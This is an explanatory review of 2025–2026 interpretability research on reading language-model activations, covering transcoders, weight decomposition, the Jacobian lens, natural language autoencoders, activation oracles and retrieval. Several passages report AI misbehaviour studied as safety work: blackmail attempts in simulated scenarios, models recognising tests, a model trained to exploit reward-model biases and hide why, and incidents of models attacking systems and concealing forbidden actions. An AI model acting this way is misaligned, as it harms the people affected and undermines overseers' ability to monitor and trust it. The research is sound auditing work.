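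Including more layers doesn't necessarily help. A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent contribute to the outputs of several later layers, and researchers use it to trace calculations through a whole model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known logical calculation, that such a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same answers. Transcoders also don't fully solve the problem of the unused curve. If a layer only rotates the curve, a transcoder can still cut it into segments and predict where each one goes. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, but regard transcoders as a step in the right direction.

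### Decomposing the weights

Another approach starts from the weights, since they are what the network calculates with. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, vᵢ, and writes the result along another, uᵢ. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the network's output. To enforce this, the method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change.

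The colours and shapes show why "in any combination" matters. Suppose the network reads only redness, with the matrix urᵀ. Let c be the direction for "circle". Someone could split this matrix into a piece for red squares and a piece for red circles:

urᵀ = ½u(r + s − c)ᵀ + ½u(r − s + c)ᵀ

On a red square, the pieces give 1 and 0 times u, and on a red circle they give 0 and 1, so each seems to detect its own combination. On a blue square they give ½ and −½. Removing both leaves the correct total of 0, but removing only one leaves an error of ½. The split therefore fails the test, while the single piece for "red" passes. An SAE has no such test, because its training doesn't use what the later layers do with the activations.

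Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, the method had less feature splitting and a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. It also worked on attention layers, where it found operations spread over several attention heads. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the intended effect.

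This is promising, but the model is tiny by today's standards, and the approach has only recently become practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the original version as needing too much compute and being too sensitive to its settings. A participant in a discussion of the 2026 paper doubted whether the method can yet separate two calculations that are both active very often, although in theory it should.

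Weight decomposition has its own training objectives, which raise the same worry as an SAE's sparsity penalty. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the resulting pieces may reflect those objectives instead of the model's calculation. The paper avoids this problem by studying models whose training forces most weights to zero, so researchers can interpret the remaining weights directly. This doesn't work for an ordinary model, where single weights often have no recognisable function. Weights, like activations, are also unlabelled, so a researcher still needs example inputs to name them.

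### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens goes back to activations, but uses the later layers to choose the directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects its final state, from which the model reads off its next word. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

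J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. If an activation extends far along the direction for "orange", it tends to make the model more likely to write "orange" at some point. Each direction therefore comes with a name, so nobody has to label examples.

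The average includes effects on later tokens, so the lens can show concepts that the model is using but not about to write. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the lens's list. On a multi-step question, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's output from each layer, gave "red" from the start. A method trained to predict the answer can therefore miss the steps that lead to it.

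Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by asking it to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the direction for its choice with the one for an alternative. This put the alternative among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials. They then made separate vectors for each concept from the model's average activations, and split them into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder:

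| Part of the concept's vector | Typical share of its variance | Alternative reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Built from lens directions | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

All the changes were equally large, but changing the remainder had almost no effect on the answer. A method that aims to explain variance would still concentrate on the remainder. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, multi-step reasoning suffered badly, but the model could still classify text and predict most ordinary words, which suggests that it uses the remainder for these tasks. The lens separates what the model can readily put into words from everything else, and doesn't show which parts the model uses.

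Success at changing what the model says is also partly guaranteed, because the method chooses directions for their effect on words. Changes to intermediate steps are better evidence. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, discusses questions such as which city is the capital of the country that makes champagne. In the middle layers, swapping the direction for the country changed the answer more effectively than swapping the one for the capital. If swapping "France" worked only because its direction resembles that of "Paris", swapping "Paris" should have been more effective.

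The reviewer is less convinced by an experiment on Claude's awareness of being tested. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Claude attempt blackmail in 13 of 180 runs of a simulated scenario, compared with none before. The edit may have removed the model's recognition that the scenario was artificial, or it may only have made the model less likely to write those words in its reasoning, which would affect what it wrote next.

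The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list containing "red" and "square" doesn't show whether the colour and shape belong to the same object, so the lens can't answer the colour-and-shape question either. Averaging can also hide a direction that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. The review predicts both missed concepts and false alarms, and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

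Results on other models are mixed. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens is a much simpler method that applies the output matrix directly to the activations. Gurnee and colleagues had mostly studied large models and left open whether small ones have the same kind of representation.

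In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the average. The new version groups each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster, mostly by discarding clusters that produce poor lists. It recovers intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

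## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens can list "red" and "square" for an activation vector, but it takes a sentence to say that one object is both. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that produces whole paragraphs about a single vector. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works on the same principle as an SAE, but its code is English text instead of a list of active latents. It therefore finds and names concepts in one step, whereas SAE latents have to be named separately.

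### From a vector to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model, which is the one whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the vector that normally represents this token with h, multiplied by a constant. The reconstructor receives only the text and has to return the original vector. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, followed by a learned linear map. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

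L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

AR is the reconstructor, and the average covers many activations and many texts sampled from the verbalizer.

An invented layer with two units shows what this loss rewards. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common: contracts, with activations (1, 0), court rulings (0.8, 0.6), recipes (−1, 0) and menus (−0.8, −0.6). The reconstructor's best response to a description is the average of all the activations that receive it. For a contract, this gives:

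| Verbalizer's text | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Some text", for every input | (0, 0) | 1 |
| "Legal text", for contracts and rulings | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| "A contract", for contracts only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| "Kettle", for contracts only | (1, 0) | 0 |

More specific descriptions reduce the reconstruction error, but "kettle" works as well as "a contract" if the verbalizer always uses it for contracts. If the reconstructor had learned to ignore the town, "a contract signed in Leeds" would also produce no error, even for a contract that never mentioned Leeds.

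The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and gradients can't pass through that choice. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer samples several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts with lower reconstruction errors more likely. If it sampled the first three texts in the table, their scores would be −1, −0.1 and 0, with an average of −0.37. Training would then make "legal text" and "a contract", which score above the average, more likely and "some text" less likely.

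When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer vector as input. They therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and described the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

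After the warm start, explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71.

### Where the English comes from

The loss contains no concept labels, but as "kettle" shows, it also doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing meaningful English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on what both models learned about language in their original training and on the summaries, which set the style and subject matter. They also penalise the verbalizer when its next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance continued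 to rise.

An NLA therefore uses much more than raw activations. Claude wrote the summaries from the passages that produced the vectors, and both parts of the NLA start with the target model's weights. The summaries pair each vector with a description of its text, which is a form of supervision, although they aren't labels for concepts chosen in advance. The prompt asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this introduces unknown biases.

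They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code within readable text. Shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mainly on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. This makes the descriptions more useful to a human reader, but they could still be false.

### Tests with known answers

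Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they knew some of what an activation should contain. For three Claude models, the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small. On a classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%, which suggests that most of this ability came from the warm start. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA reveals something new.

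In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a capable enough model could find the clues there. The NLA explanations contained information that Qwen had extracted from the text but couldn't readily state.

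In Bazzani and Mossing's study, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, some fell even though reconstruction continued to improve. The explanations became less useful for working out when a book was written, and less likely to mention a plausible method behind Qwen's answer to a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces such information with details that do more to reduce the reconstruction error. If so, an NLA with higher explained variance could be worse for auditing a model.

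### Editing an explanation to change the output

To test whether a model uses what an explanation describes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and turned them back into vectors. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. With Δ as the difference between the two results, they changed the activation at the line break to

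h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt "mouse" vector, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

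The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. They interpret this as a change in the model's belief about what earns a reward. But the effect was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

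In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue for a weaker interpretation. Steering with the difference adds the meaning of the edit to the activation, which may affect the model much like a written instruction that even numbers lose points. The experiment would then show that this part of the activation affects the answer, but not that it is a belief.

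### Explaining and auditing a model's behaviour

NLAs have been most useful when researchers did not know what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's text, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

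The NLA's output led the team to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

In a more systematic test, an AI agent had to discover what linked the odd behaviours of a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why.

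According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA gave no benefit.

The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. Its training text contained none of the invented documents, but it started from the weights of the model under investigation, which had learned from those documents. The result supports using NLAs to reveal what a model has learned, provided researchers can copy its weights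 and choose a suitable layer.

### False details and recurring themes

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the input. In the rhyme example, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract checkable claims from explanations of ordinary text and judge whether they were true. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation could identify the subject correctly but name a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

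The loss is one reason for this. In the invented layer, describing a contract as a recipe would lead the reconstructor to (−1, 0), with a squared error of 4. Describing it as a court ruling would lead to (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.4. Getting the theme wrong therefore produces ten times as much error as getting the kind of legal text wrong. In the real NLAs, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

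Repetition was a more practical guide to whether a claim was true. When the researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations often share a theme, while the verbalizer generates each text separately and may fill in different details each time. The texts aren't fully independent evidence, though, because the same verbalizer produces them all and may repeat its biases.

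Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding 50 training steps that used Claude to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text. Auditors most want to rely on claims about a model's reasoning, which usually can't be checked this way.

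### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. "Kettle" is an extreme example. A more realistic one is a text that quotes the last few words of the input. The reconstructor could run those words through its copy of the target model's layers and get a similar vector, even though the text doesn't describe how the model interprets them.

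This strategy, known as text inversion, could account for much of an NLA's score. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of the input instead of an explanation, and it reached an explained variance of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Since nearby text alone can reach 0.64, an explained variance between 0.6 and 0.8 isn't strong evidence of insight into the model.

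Tests on fine-tuned models provide better evidence that the verbalizer's explanations depend on more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The same prompt produced different explanations for three models with different secrets, so the differences can't have come from copying the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and applied an NLA to the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models, although NLAs did worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, a broader change.

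Claims about what a model believes are harder to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests. They examined 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the explanations mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no response mentioned a suspicion of being tested. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

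These results show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld note that this could be the artificial style or familiar format of a prompt, since the same changes would affect these too. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared in its written reasoning more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

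### Activation oracles

An NLA describes a vector without being given a question, whereas an activation oracle answers a specific one, such as whether the user seems to be a teenager. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this with examples whose answers they could obtain from the text that produced the activations. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the training set had about a million examples: some 60,000 questions with answers, 300,000 tasks that involved recovering a system prompt, and 600,000 that involved identifying words before or after a given position. The method therefore relies explicitly on labels, although a computer can produce many of them.

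The oracles also worked on tasks that differed from their training. A summary from the research programme MATS reports that the best ones matched or beat earlier methods with access to a model's internals on all four main tasks, and beat every other method on three. However, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles invented details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes could have come from text inversion, which is unsurprising because most of the training involves predicting nearby words. An oracle can also answer from general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to discourage these shortcuts and reports modest improvements.

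A question can also suggest its own answer, so an oracle may say yes when a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted gives stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to about 10%. NLA training improved the oracles, but training the model instead to reproduce the words before an activation took less compute and was often about as good.

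### Looking up similar activations

If these systems mainly reproduce what was in their training text, a searchable collection of that text might work as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested this with HARP, which doesn't train a new model. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million activation vectors, each with the text around its token. They gave a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, tools to search the collection and do simple calculations on the vectors.

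To describe a new activation a, the agent retrieves the stored vectors that are most similar to it and looks for a common theme in their texts. It averages the vectors that fit the theme to get a direction u of length 1, and removes that direction:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

It then searches again with a′. Suppose an activation combines a "music" direction at strength 2 with a perpendicular "law" direction at strength 1. The first search would return mostly texts about music. Removing the music direction leaves only the law direction, so the second search would return legal texts.

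On summaries of US bills and short Wikipedia passages, HARP's lists covered the main concepts better than those from an SAE or an activation oracle. On the other tasks, the scores were:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against near misses only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards a concept (AxBench score) | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
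| Guessing a fine-tuned model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the gender a model assumes for its user | 94% | 91% | 72% |

According to the paper's abstract, HARP outperforms both alternatives at revealing secrets, but the oracle was better at guessing secret words. HARP's 73% is still notable because it came from one search per activation. That score includes related guesses, such as "music" when the word was "song".

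The comparison favours HARP in some respects. Its first collection contained few legal documents, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some before the final test on bills, but they did not change the SAE or the oracle. To detect a named concept, the agent, a language model, wrote a small labelled data set of 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The SAE was limited to the latent whose published description defined the concept, a method AxBench had already shown to be weak.

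Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained methods don't yet extract insights beyond their training data. Their results justify using retrieval as a baseline, but they tested only one SAE, one oracle and no NLA, which isn't enough to support the broader conclusion. Besides raw activations, HARP needs the stored texts, the agent's knowledge and, for some tasks, the ability to run new sentences through the target model.

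### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was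 representing when it acted.

NLAs need a lot of compute, which limits how widely researchers can use them. An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text before translating them. This helped to detect when Qwen had made up information, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

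Lindsey writes that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor activations directly. NLAs are still not fully reliable. In its May announcement, Anthropic said its researchers try to confirm what an explanation suggests by an independent method before they fully trust it.
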